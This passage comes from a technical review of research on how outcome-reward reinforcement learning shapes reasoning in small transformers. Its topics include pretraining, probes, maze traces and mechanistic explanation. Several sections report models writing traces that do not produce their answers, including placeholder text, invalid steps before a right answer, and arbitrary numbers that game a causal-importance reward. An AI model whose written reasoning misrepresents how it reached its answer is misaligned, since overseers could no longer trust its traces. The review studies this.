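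The two methods can thus differ when a step happens to be unusually common in a small group. Abdulsalam and colleagues used groups of four, where chance has a large effect. They also show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would change the model in the same direction. The formula therefore makes GRPO's selectivity plausible but does not show that this mechanism explains the whole difference they measured.

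### What pretraining has to supply

GRPO can only select among steps that the model already writes now and then. To find out which pretraining makes the shortcuts reachable, Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a contraction weight, ρ, which controls how often the pretraining data contracts a string instead of expanding it. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, all otherwise equally likely, the chance of a contraction is

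ρ / (3 + ρ)

This is 1/4 for ρ = 1 and 4/7 (about 57%) for ρ = 4, the value used in the main experiment. A higher weight also produces longer runs of consecutive contractions.

With a low weight, the model never reliably learned macro or parallel steps from the reward. With higher weights, it learned them earlier and used them more. To separate the effect of the number of contractions from that of their order, the researchers created a control dataset with about as many contractions as the data for ρ = 2, but fewer in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like the one with ρ = 1 because the control data had too few sequences in which one contraction led to the next.

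Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining must supply procedures that reinforcement learning can compress, not just individual rules. A simpler possibility is that a model with little practice at consecutive contractions, which make up the entire rewarded task, starts with fewer successes and so gets less signal from the reward. The result depends on the base model under both explanations, but they differ on whether more easy problems during reinforcement learning could make up for the missing practice.

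In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence in small pretrained models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with PPO. Both started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

They looked for four habits in the traces: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen's base model showed all four more often than Llama's. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces in which the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed these habits. After this preparation, which they call priming, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning.

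Priming worked equally well when every trace ended in a wrong answer, so the traces did not need to contain correct solutions. Extra length alone did not help, since Llama stayed at about 30 to 35% after priming with traces that were empty or filled with placeholder tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model primed with all four habits kept backtracking and checking but gradually stopped setting subgoals and working backwards.

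These traces came from Countdown, so they might have taught Llama something about the puzzle. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text that displayed the habits. After reinforcement learning, this model also matched Qwen. Text rewritten in the same format but without the habits helped little. This is strong evidence that whether an outcome reward works can depend on the base model's habits. It supports the view that reinforcement learning strengthens what is already present, though having a habit such as backtracking is not the same as already having the solutions the model later finds with it.

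In a larger study of the same question, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on human games. The models then learned to write out possible continuations before moving, and GRPO rewarded them only if they played every move of a puzzle's solution correctly. Models that had predicted human moves better in pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of −0.93 to −0.99 between pretraining loss and final score. Models that had seen more games also improved faster.

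Shen and colleagues measured the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning. If training only sharpened the model's preferences, it would raise all the old probabilities to the same power and rescale them. That formula fitted only moderately well, and the best power varied widely between positions. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already preferred.

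This mixture helps explain why first-attempt scores rose while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models. By the definitions above, many of the surfaced moves were present but rare before reinforcement learning, so the mixture does not show that the correct moves were absent. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts.

### Boolean circuits in a pretrained model

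The macros in the grammar are fixed strings, so the from-scratch model might have memorised the profitable ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, where a primitive step eliminates one gate and a macro eliminates several at once. For example, a primitive solution to A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) first replaces B ⊕ B with "false", because ⊕ (exclusive or) is true only when its inputs differ, and then simplifies the rest to A. A macro reduces the whole expression to A in one step.

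The researchers taught Qwen only single eliminations, using gates with meaningless names, and limited each solution to 128 tokens. Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but few of those that needed macros, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four harder levels within 16 attempts. All of these solutions contained a valid macro and no invalid steps.

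Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not succeed by memorising strings. The next table shows how often the model used each simplification correctly where it applied. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not", and X and Y can be any expression.

| Simplification | Needed during training | Used correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
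| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The third simplification is evidence of a reusable operation, since the model extended what it had learned to a case it had never needed. But it resembles the first two, because the bracket has a constant value in all three. The fourth requires a different idea, and the model never used it.

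The experiment shows that GRPO made valid macros accessible to Qwen, but it cannot establish that those simplifications were new to the model. Even though the names are meaningless, Qwen may recognise a gate as a familiar one after learning what it does, and then draw on Boolean algebra from its pretraining.

### Tic-Tac-Toe and the case against new abstractions

Nagar and Tan (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* They used GRPO to train three pretrained models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to choose the best move in Tic-Tac-Toe, with rewards for good moves, legal moves and the right format. After training, the best model chose an optimal move in 74% of test positions. Before training, the models did so in at most 8%, even when forced to use the required format.

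Nagar and Tan used sparse autoencoders to see what had changed inside. These break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They also trained probes on the raw vectors of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Property of the position | Base model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
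| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Patterns along rows, columns and diagonals | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Equivalence under rotation or reflection | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Training did not make any of these properties easier to read, but it changed which of them dominated. Before training, positions in a two-dimensional map of a middle layer's vectors were grouped mainly by whose turn it was. Afterwards, they were grouped mainly by the stage of the game. Nagar and Tan conclude that GRPO "neither adds nor removes concept information" and only reorganises it, so that the model relies more on facts already explicit in the prompt. The model's play partly supports this. When they showed it rotated or reflected versions of the same board, it chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time.

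Two studies of mathematical reasoning disagree about whether reinforcement learning builds anything new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes a model's output probabilities but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features whose association with reasoning was close to zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as a sign that training built new reasoning behaviours. However, a feature may become associated with reasoning because the model uses old information in a new way, so the stronger association does not prove that the features represent anything new.

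### Why the results differ

The studies looked for new strategies in different places. Abdulsalam and colleagues examined the steps in the reasoning trace. Nagar and Tan read the model's vectors at the last token of the prompt, before the trace began. They acknowledge that their measurement would miss a circuit active only during reasoning.

Nagar and Tan also tested for seven properties, most of them chosen in advance, so they could have missed a useful idea outside that list. In the grammar, by contrast, a program recognises any valid shortcut, including ones the researchers never thought of. The Tic-Tac-Toe model's play improved enormously while the probe scores stayed flat, so the probes did not measure whatever caused the improvement. It may have been better use of old information, as Nagar and Tan believe, but flat scores are also consistent with a new procedure that uses the same information.

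The tasks also differ in what a model must learn to succeed. A model cannot solve a difficulty-5 string within the token limit unless it uses shortcuts. A Tic-Tac-Toe model can choose good moves without detecting that two boards are mirror images, so the reward does little to encourage learning symmetry.

Training length may also matter. Nagar and Tan stopped after 2,240 steps, while macros in the grammar began to spread only at about iteration 5,000. The models and tasks are too different to compare step by step, but a study of the grammar that stopped at iteration 2,240 would have found only that primitive steps became more reliable, and might have concluded that GRPO only strengthens strategies the model already had.

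Studies probably disagree about pass@k mostly because their base models start with different abilities. On mathematics benchmarks, a base model given hundreds of attempts already solves most of what the trained model can solve, so training can add little except reliability. The same was true of the 17-million-parameter Countdown model that had learned only from correct solutions. The clearest gains at large k come from tasks where the base model can carry out the parts of a solution but almost never produces a complete one, and where easier problems provide the first rewards.

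Evidence for strategies without such parts is much weaker. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics problems greatly improved the skills it trained, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new kind of strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate moving objects. The model's success rate jumped after about 200 steps, and it could then combine the kinds of motion it had practised. It still scored close to zero on qualitatively different kinds of motion, such as special periodic paths.

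## Whether the written steps do the reasoning

Much of the evidence on what outcome rewards teach comes from reading traces. Researchers count it as search when a Countdown model lists failed attempts, and as a shortcut when a rewrite model merges two rules. Both interpretations assume that the written steps help produce the answer, but a model could compute its answer first and then write steps that have no effect on it.

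### Three properties of a trace

A trace is valid if every step in it is correct. It is causally important if changing it would change the model's answer. It is sufficient if someone who reads the trace but not the question could work out the answer. The table gives three traces that a model might write for the question 17 + 25 + 8 before it answers 50.

| Trace | How the model gets its answer | Valid | Causally important | Sufficient |
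|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 = 42, 42 + 8 = 50 | It would answer 50 without the trace | Yes | No | Yes |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | It can add only two numbers at a time, so it needs the 42 | Yes | Yes | No, because the 8 is missing |
| 17 + 25 = 43, 43 + 8 = 50 | It copies the last number it wrote | No | Yes | Yes |

A reader can judge from the text whether the written steps are valid and whether they are sufficient to reach the answer. How much the steps affect the answer depends on the model that wrote them, so researchers have to alter the steps and check whether the model's answer changes.

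All three traces receive the same outcome reward because they end in the right answer. When a model depends on its trace, correct steps usually raise its chance of success, so the reward indirectly favours them. When the model can find the answer without the trace, traces with incorrect steps succeed as often as traces with correct ones, so the reward does not keep the trace meaningful.

### Traces before and after GRPO

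Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how traces change during this kind of training. They used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzle generators. For each task, the models trained on 20,000 examples and could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering.

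Their first measure is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the trace off after each token and make the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T its probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a probability of 10% throughout the first half of the trace and 90% throughout the second, the divergence is about 0.53 bits in the first half and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the answer has a probability of 90% from the first token, CIR is zero.

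A model can rely on its trace and still have a low CIR score. For example, if it works out the answer in the first tenth of the trace and spends the rest checking it, its CIR is only about 0.05, even though it needed that first tenth.

The second measure is the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and ask another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the steps to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of traces for which the two answers match. A trace that leads to a wrong answer can therefore still count as sufficient.

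With Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Countdown was among the tasks where CIR rose, which is reassuring for the many studies that interpret Countdown traces. On other puzzles, the trace shrank to a restatement of the rules. Llama's trace for Futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

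Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer the same tasks directly, and this comparison is stronger evidence than either score. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models trained to write a trace finished about 5 percentage points less accurate than those trained without one. On the remaining tasks, the models that wrote a trace finished 18 points more accurate. Low scores therefore mostly identify traces that the model could do without.

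CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose by nearly that much, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

Even there, a better score does not mean the trace is valid. One problem asks for the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. The trained model correctly answers 4.5, but it calculates the area of a triangle with base 6 and height 1.5. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). A reader could miss this error because the final answer is right.

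In other experiments with small models, validity also lagged behind accuracy. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-0.5B on school word problems. This made the steps more consistent with one another, but did not necessarily make the whole solution valid. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), the highest trace validity was only 0.60, and reaching it required a reward that gave 90% of its weight to the intermediate steps.

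### Two ways to make traces matter more

Yu and colleagues tried to improve the traces on eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate a few worked explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed. The table shows the approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

| Explanations imitated first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
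| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50 to 63% with the larger sets of them. A working trace would therefore have helped on these tasks, but training with the outcome reward alone did not produce one. The model instead answered almost directly, which limited its accuracy.

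The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the outcome reward. With equal weights, rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR score by copying the question into the trace, but the improvement remained when Yu and colleagues repeated the test with paraphrases of the question removed.

However, rewarding causal importance does not make the steps correct. One task asks how many swaps would turn a short string of zeros and ones into an alternating one. Yu and colleagues print a trace in which the model rewarded for CIR writes two lists of about 20 seemingly arbitrary numbers, then answers 557, far more swaps than such a string could need. The model could hardly have predicted 557 before it wrote the lists, so such a trace can get a high CIR score.

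### Tasks that a single pass cannot solve

Whether a model can answer without its trace depends partly on how many sequential steps the task requires. The proof about chain identification established that a transformer without a trace must fail on some input, but did not show how often. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result about average accuracy. It defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy of any circuit with a fixed number of layers. This ceiling also limits the accuracy of a transformer that answers after a fixed number of passes, however it was trained.

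Their main task uses A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The model receives a list of n random rearrangements and must name the single rearrangement equivalent to carrying them out in order. A random guess is right one time in 60, or 1.67%. If a standard conjecture about circuits holds, the model can do practically no better than guessing on long lists without a trace. A trace makes the task easy because the model can write the running result after each rearrangement.

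If someone replaces the finished trace with meaningless filler, the model has to answer in one more pass over the question and the filler, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. No training method can overcome this limit for lists of every length.

A second theorem shows that simple computations cannot imitate a successful trace:

accuracy with the trace − ceiling ≤ imitation error

The imitation error is the average total variation distance between the model's traces and those of any circuit with a fixed number of layers. If a model is 80% accurate on long lists, that distance is at least about 0.78, where 1 means no overlap. The third theorem concerns the end of the trace, where the model produces its answer in one pass. All the work that needs many sequential steps must therefore already be in the trace.

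He et al. tested whether the written steps do the reasoning in transformers of two, four and eight layers, trained from scratch. Models that had learned by imitation to write out running results solved lists of up to 128 rearrangements with 100% accuracy. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced these traces, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained without a trace, but with the correct running result as a target at every position, could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

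They also ran three reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO, PPO and RLOO. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others. They started from four-layer models that had partly learned the trace by imitation, then trained them on lists of 32 and rewarded only the final answer. The trained models scored 71% to 80% with their traces and 1.4% to 1.9% without them. An earlier attempt started from models that were already perfect, so every rollout earned the full reward and the models learned nothing.

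This experiment shows that three common algorithms leave a model dependent on a trace it has already learned to use, but not that the algorithms would have produced the trace. The theorem also explains less of the drop than it may seem to, because a four-layer model can follow about 30 rearrangements without writing anything, close to the 32 in the test.

These experiments and the results on ReasoningGym suggest that a trace matters most when the task exceeds what the model can compute in one forward pass, and that an outcome reward can leave the trace empty when one pass is enough.

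### Models that depend on a trace they could do without

He and colleagues' own control tasks do not fully fit this account. One is addition modulo 60, which has a ceiling of 100%, and a four-layer model trained without a trace solved it. Yet the models that had learned to write running sums still fell to chance without their traces. On parity, where the model has to tell whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, models that had learned to write traces also fell to chance without them, even though 15 of 18 models trained without a trace succeeded.

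Larger models behaved similarly. He and colleagues gave the A5 task, described as turning an object, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest solved 62% of lists with four turns when it could use its trace, and about 1% when filler replaced the trace. They had expected the filler to do little harm on tasks with a ceiling of 100%, but report that this prediction failed. The models had also worked through those tasks step by step.

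The regularity therefore implies that if a model succeeds on a task far above the ceiling, its trace matters. But a trace that matters doesn't show that the task was above the ceiling, because the task may have been solvable in one pass even though the model never learned to do it that way.

Training can also find much less than the architecture allows. He and colleagues trained some four-layer models to write only every second running result, or fewer, and all of them stayed at chance. The failure probably came from training, because writing every second result requires each step to combine only two new rearrangements with the running result, and a model of this depth can follow about 30. He and colleagues take the failure as evidence that the trace must grow with the input, but a trace with half as many steps also grows with the input.

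Shuffling a trace can also mislead researchers, because a drop in accuracy can come from the way a model reads its trace, even if the answer is still there. He and colleagues built two transformers by hand that write identical traces and answer perfectly. When they shuffled the tokens of the trace, one model kept an accuracy of 100% and the other fell to under 2%. The first looks for the most frequent token, while the second begins by checking that the trace has its usual form. Replacing the trace with something unrelated avoids this problem on tasks whose ceiling is at chance.

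This matters for their results on mathematics. On two sets of competition problems and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy without their reasoning traces. Shuffling the sentences in the traces changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Once the trace is written, the model may only have to find the sentence that contains the answer, so the order could still have mattered while the model was writing it. Qwen3 models that He and colleagues had trained further with GRPO mostly showed the same pattern, even when the reward was random.

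### What a trace changes inside a counting model

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of two existing general models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, as they count records scattered through a long text, such as audit scores for cities. Letting the models write a trace raised their accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in twelve comparisons. Shan and colleagues did no reinforcement learning of their own.

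When the model answers without writing a trace, some attention heads spread their attention over all the records at once just before the answer. When it writes a trace, it lists the records one by one, and other heads attend mainly to the next record on the list. The running count is also much clearer in the model's internal vectors when there is a trace. On texts with ten records, a simple classifier could identify Qwen's running count from 98% of the vectors at listed items, compared with only 46% of the vectors at the records themselves when there was no trace.

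Shan and colleagues then tested whether the models use these vectors. They copied the vectors of one listed item into the item before it. In 24 of 30 trials, Qwen skipped a record and continued from the later position. It never did so when they copied in the item's own vectors. The copied vectors contain the city's name as well as the count, so Qwen may have continued from the name.

Shan and colleagues also tested which text the answer causally depends on. After a model had finished its list, they set all the internal vectors at the original records to zero, and accuracy did not change. When they did the same to the trace, accuracy fell from 97% to 1% for Qwen and from 70% to 15% for Gemma, so these models are counting the items in their own list by the time they answer.

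The same contrast appeared in two transformers with 12.7 million parameters, trained from scratch by imitation and without reinforcement learning. They had to count how often three given letters occurred among 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare, and the count was always between 1 and 10. The model that first listed each occurrence reached 95% accuracy, compared with 21% for the one that answered directly. Each model was trained only once, but the difference is large.

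Zeroing the trace in the small model reduced its accuracy from 95% to 59%, which is still far above the 21% accuracy of the model without a trace. One possible reason is that zeroing leaves every token in its place. Each listed letter takes up two tokens, so the length of the trace still indicates the count.

Counting requires few sequential steps, because a circuit with a few layers can add up signals from many positions at once. The trace helped because neither the small model nor the large ones had learned to count accurately in one pass. The limit in the regularity is better understood as what a particular model has learned to compute in one pass, which can be far less than its architecture permits.

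### Written reductions and unfamiliar brackets

Valle and Reid's bracket models, which learned by imitation without reinforcement learning, fit this revised version fairly well. They hardly need a trace on strings like those they were trained on. The table shows how accurately they found the path to the deepest pair when training left out a range of depths.

| Depths left out of training | No trace | Trace | Dots instead of a trace |
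|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80.5% | 98.0% | 4.3% |
| Highest | 50.9% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Lowest | 39.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |

The trace helps where the direct answer becomes unreliable, except at the lowest depths. Each step deletes one pair of brackets, so a string of 32 pairs needs 12 steps if its depth is 20, but 27 if its depth is 5. Shallow strings therefore require longer traces than any the model practised, and the model can't carry them through.

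Valle and Reid conclude from the results with dots that the content of the trace matters, not just the additional tokens. The conclusion is reasonable, but the models trained to produce dots did far worse than those with no trace. Learning to produce dots evidently hurt performance in itself, so comparing dots with a real trace exaggerates how much the content contributes.

The models sometimes gave a right answer after an invalid trace. This was rare at the middle depths, but at the lowest depths such cases made up 13.0 of the 21.6 percentage points of accuracy. A trace counts as valid only if every step matches a step of the reference solution token for token, so some of the invalid traces may contain only harmless deviations.

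### Right answers after wrong traces in mazes

The strongest evidence against reading traces literally comes from experiments with mazes. Researchers at Arizona State University trained transformers on the steps of A*, a standard search program. A* gives each cell a score, which is the number of moves from the start plus an estimate of the number left to the goal, and always explores the cell with the lowest score next. The trace records every cell that the program considers or finishes with. The answer, a path through a 30 × 30 grid, follows the trace.

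In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested whether harder mazes lead to longer traces. Their model had about 380 million parameters, more than most models trained from scratch, and learned from 500,000 mazes without reinforcement learning. It solved 80% of new mazes of the same type. On those mazes, trace length roughly followed the number of steps A* needed, but this relationship disappeared on mazes built by a different method. In grids without walls, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases, and some traces ran to the 32,000-token limit.

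Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how familiar a problem is more than how hard it is. Their results support this for their model and are a good reason not to treat length as a measure of effort, but they don't show that the traces were useless on familiar mazes. A model that fails on 95% of empty grids has not learned A* in a general form, so its traces on those grids reveal little about how it succeeds elsewhere.

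In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the content of the written steps matters, using maze-solving models with about 500 million parameters. Models trained on correct A* traces often wrote an invalid trace but still found a correct path. The researchers then paired each maze in the training data with the trace of a different maze. Models trained on this data did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar types of maze.

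This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trace helps by supplying intermediate results. Part of the explanation may be that the model writes the path one move at a time and can read its earlier moves, so it never has to solve the maze in a single pass. But models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained on paths alone, and models trained on swapped traces did similarly well, so an irrelevant trace seems better than none. *Position* (2025), from the same group, suggests that the model may benefit from any consistent pattern in its training data. The extra tokens might also allow more parallel computation, although in Valle and Reid's models extra tokens without content did only harm.

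Valmeekam and colleagues then trained their models with GRPO, rewarding only the solution. Accuracy rose on both familiar and unfamiliar mazes. The traces did not consistently become more valid, and in some models trained on correct traces they became less valid. The models trained on swapped traces also became more accurate, though almost all of their traces remained invalid.

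## How complete the mechanistic explanations are

A model can answer correctly after an invalid trace, so researchers also have to examine the computation inside it. Small models are attractive partly because this looks feasible. A model with a million parameters may have only a handful of attention heads, and a researcher can test each one in turn. Researchers hope to reverse-engineer such models completely, but so far they have done so only for models far smaller or simpler than those in most reasoning experiments.

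### Five grades of explanation

People use the word "explained" for very different amounts of evidence. The table lists five grades of evidence, illustrated with a model that has just written a Countdown attempt and must mark it as a success or failure.

| Grade | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|
| Output audit | How often the verdicts are right, according to a program that checks them |
| Readable variable | A probe can tell from the model's internal vectors whether the attempt hit the target |
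| Necessary component | The model stops giving the right verdicts when certain heads are off |
| Sufficient circuit | The model still gives the right verdicts when everything outside certain components is off |
| Proof from the weights | The weights imply which verdict the model gives for every attempt in a stated range |

Auditing a model's outputs does not reveal the mechanism that produces them. Probes may find a variable that the model does not use. For example, probes on Nagar and Tan's Tic-Tac-Toe models could perfectly separate impossible boards from possible ones, yet the models played ordinary legal moves on both. A necessary component may work only together with others that nobody has identified, and a circuit that is sufficient on the tested inputs may not be sufficient on others.

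A grade also applies only to one behaviour and one range of inputs. For example, researchers may have a circuit that is sufficient to produce the behaviour on short problems, but only a probe for long ones.

### Sorting by swaps

A very simple transformer trained by reward is a good candidate for a complete explanation. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 475 such models from scratch with PPO. Each had an embedding layer, one attention head and linear output layers. Each model was given six or eight numbers in random order and, without a chain of thought, swapped two neighbours at a time until the list was in order. The reward was 1 for the swap that completed the sorting and -0.001 for every other swap.

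On the six-number task, 99.2% of the models whose token vectors had more than 16 entries chose a correct swap for all 720 possible orders. Only 37.4% of the eight-number models did so for all 40,320 orders.

Bhalla and colleagues found that in the successful models, the attention weights at the last position tend to increase with the size of the numbers, and the model tends to swap the two neighbours whose weights differ most. Suppose the list is 2, 5, 1 and the weights are 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. The largest difference is the drop from 0.60 to 0.15, so the model swaps 5 and 1.

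Both regularities are only approximate. In six-number models with large enough vectors, the weights put about 87% of pairs in the right order, leaving 2 of 15 wrong. In accurate eight-number models, the figure was 78%, leaving about 6 of 28 wrong. The largest gap predicted 76% to 77% of the swaps, and one of the two largest gaps predicted more than 90%. The largest-gap rule therefore fails to predict almost a quarter of the swaps. Few of these are mistakes, because the models hardly ever make a wrong swap and several swaps can be correct at once. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the two regularities together form a simple circuit, but they base this on these matches rather than on ablations.

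The internal order became clearer as vector length increased to about 30 entries, even though accuracy had levelled off at a much shorter length. So two models with the same accuracy can differ in how easy they are to explain.

The next table places the main studies of reinforcement-trained transformers on the scale.

| Study | Model | Task | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | Provable, one attention layer | Chain identification | Proof from the weights |
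| Yang and colleagues | Provable, two attention heads | Search in a hidden tree | Proof from the weights |
| Bhalla and colleagues | From scratch, one attention head | Sorting by swaps | Readable variable |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | From scratch, about 38 million parameters | String rewriting | Output audit |
| *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* | Small pretrained, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Building Countdown expressions | Output audit |
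| Nagar and Tan | Small pretrained, 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters | Tic-Tac-Toe | Readable variables, with interventions that trace the decision to the late layers |
| Lee and colleagues | Small pretrained, 3 billion parameters | Checking Countdown answers | Necessary component |

Only the provable models reach the highest grade. Among the other models, the strongest causal evidence is for the three verification heads in the Countdown model. None of these studies identifies a sufficient circuit in a model from the two larger classes.

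### Two fuller accounts of search

The most complete accounts of how transformers search come from models trained by supervision, without a reward.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's arrows in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the model writes the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It writes only the path, so it must find each next step in a single pass through its layers.

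The model works backwards from the goal. Suppose the arrows include 2 → 5, 5 → 8 and 8 → 3, the goal is 3, and the path has reached 2.

1. The first layer copies the start of each arrow to the position of its end, so the position of 3 now also contains 8. It also copies the goal, 3, to the last position, where the model will produce its next token.
2. The second layer finds the arrow that ends at 3 and copies its start, 8, to the last position.
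3. The third layer finds the arrow that ends at 8 and copies its start, 5. Since 5 is a child of 2, it is the next step.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that climb the tree "deduction heads". Each one climbs one level, so the five layers after the first can climb five levels.

The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different input, chosen so that the two outputs should mean the same thing if the account is right. The account implies that the head in layer 4 writes the node three levels above the goal, so they took pairs of trees that shared this node and moved the head's output from one tree to the other. If the head also carried other information that the model needed, performance would fall. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept nearly all of its performance. This is stronger evidence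 than an ablation would give, because it tests what the head's output represents as well as whether the model needs it.

The account is less complete for longer paths. The heads in the first four layers still behave as described, but the last two heads do not. The model also climbs from several other nodes in parallel, stores these partial paths at positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins them. When the researchers replaced the stored partial paths, predictions for paths of up to four steps did not change, those for five steps changed slightly, and those for longer paths changed a lot. Even on long paths, the predictions did not depend on the partial paths alone. As a fallback, the last two heads raise the scores of the current node's children and lower those of leaves, which lets the model make a reasonable guess.

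Brinkmann and colleagues also analysed only inputs that list the arrows from the leaves up to the root, although they had trained the model on shuffled lists. Their account comes close to describing a sufficient circuit for short paths in this order, but it is partial for other inputs.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a faster method in another six-layer model. The task was to name the next point on a path through a graph of up to 41 points. They built the training examples so that simple shortcuts failed and the number of steps the model had to look ahead was evenly distributed. After training on 883 million examples, the model was right at least 96% of the time at every look-ahead distance.

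In this model, the position of each point holds a set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges sets. If the set for point 1 contains 3 and the set for point 3 contains 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for point 1. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer, whereas a deduction head adds only one step.

Saparov and colleagues traced the model's computation without starting from a guess about particular heads. For each input, they changed the attention weights one at a time and kept those that affected the answer, either directly or through a later layer. They then altered individual points and positions in the input to find what information each remaining attention operation depended on. Finally, they rebuilt the computation from the first layer upwards, keeping an operation only if earlier ones had supplied the information it needed and it lay on a route to the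 output.

They applied this procedure to 2,000 inputs and found an unbroken chain of merges in 92% to 99% of the inputs, depending on the distance, compared with at most 5% in an untrained model. This is good evidence that the model merges paths, but weaker evidence that merging determines its answers. Another model, trained on ordinary random graphs, was right only 26% of the time when it had to look five steps ahead. The procedure still found path merging in 88% of those inputs, so the algorithm can appear in the reconstructed computation even when the model usually answers wrongly.

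The explanation also covers only graphs small enough for the model to learn. With eight layers, the share of training runs that mastered the task fell towards zero as the maximum graph size rose to 50 points. At 31 points, the amount of training needed had no clear relation to model size, across models with 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters. When the model could write out its search, three layers were enough, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. All these models were trained from scratch with supervised learning, so the results do not show what other kinds of training or much larger models can achieve.

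### Whether reinforcement learning gets in the way

Researchers could apply causal scrubbing to a reinforcement-trained model in the same way as to Brinkmann and colleagues' model. A model's weights are fixed once training ends, however it was trained. Sampling adds randomness only after the model has computed its probabilities, so the same text produces the same internal vectors each time.

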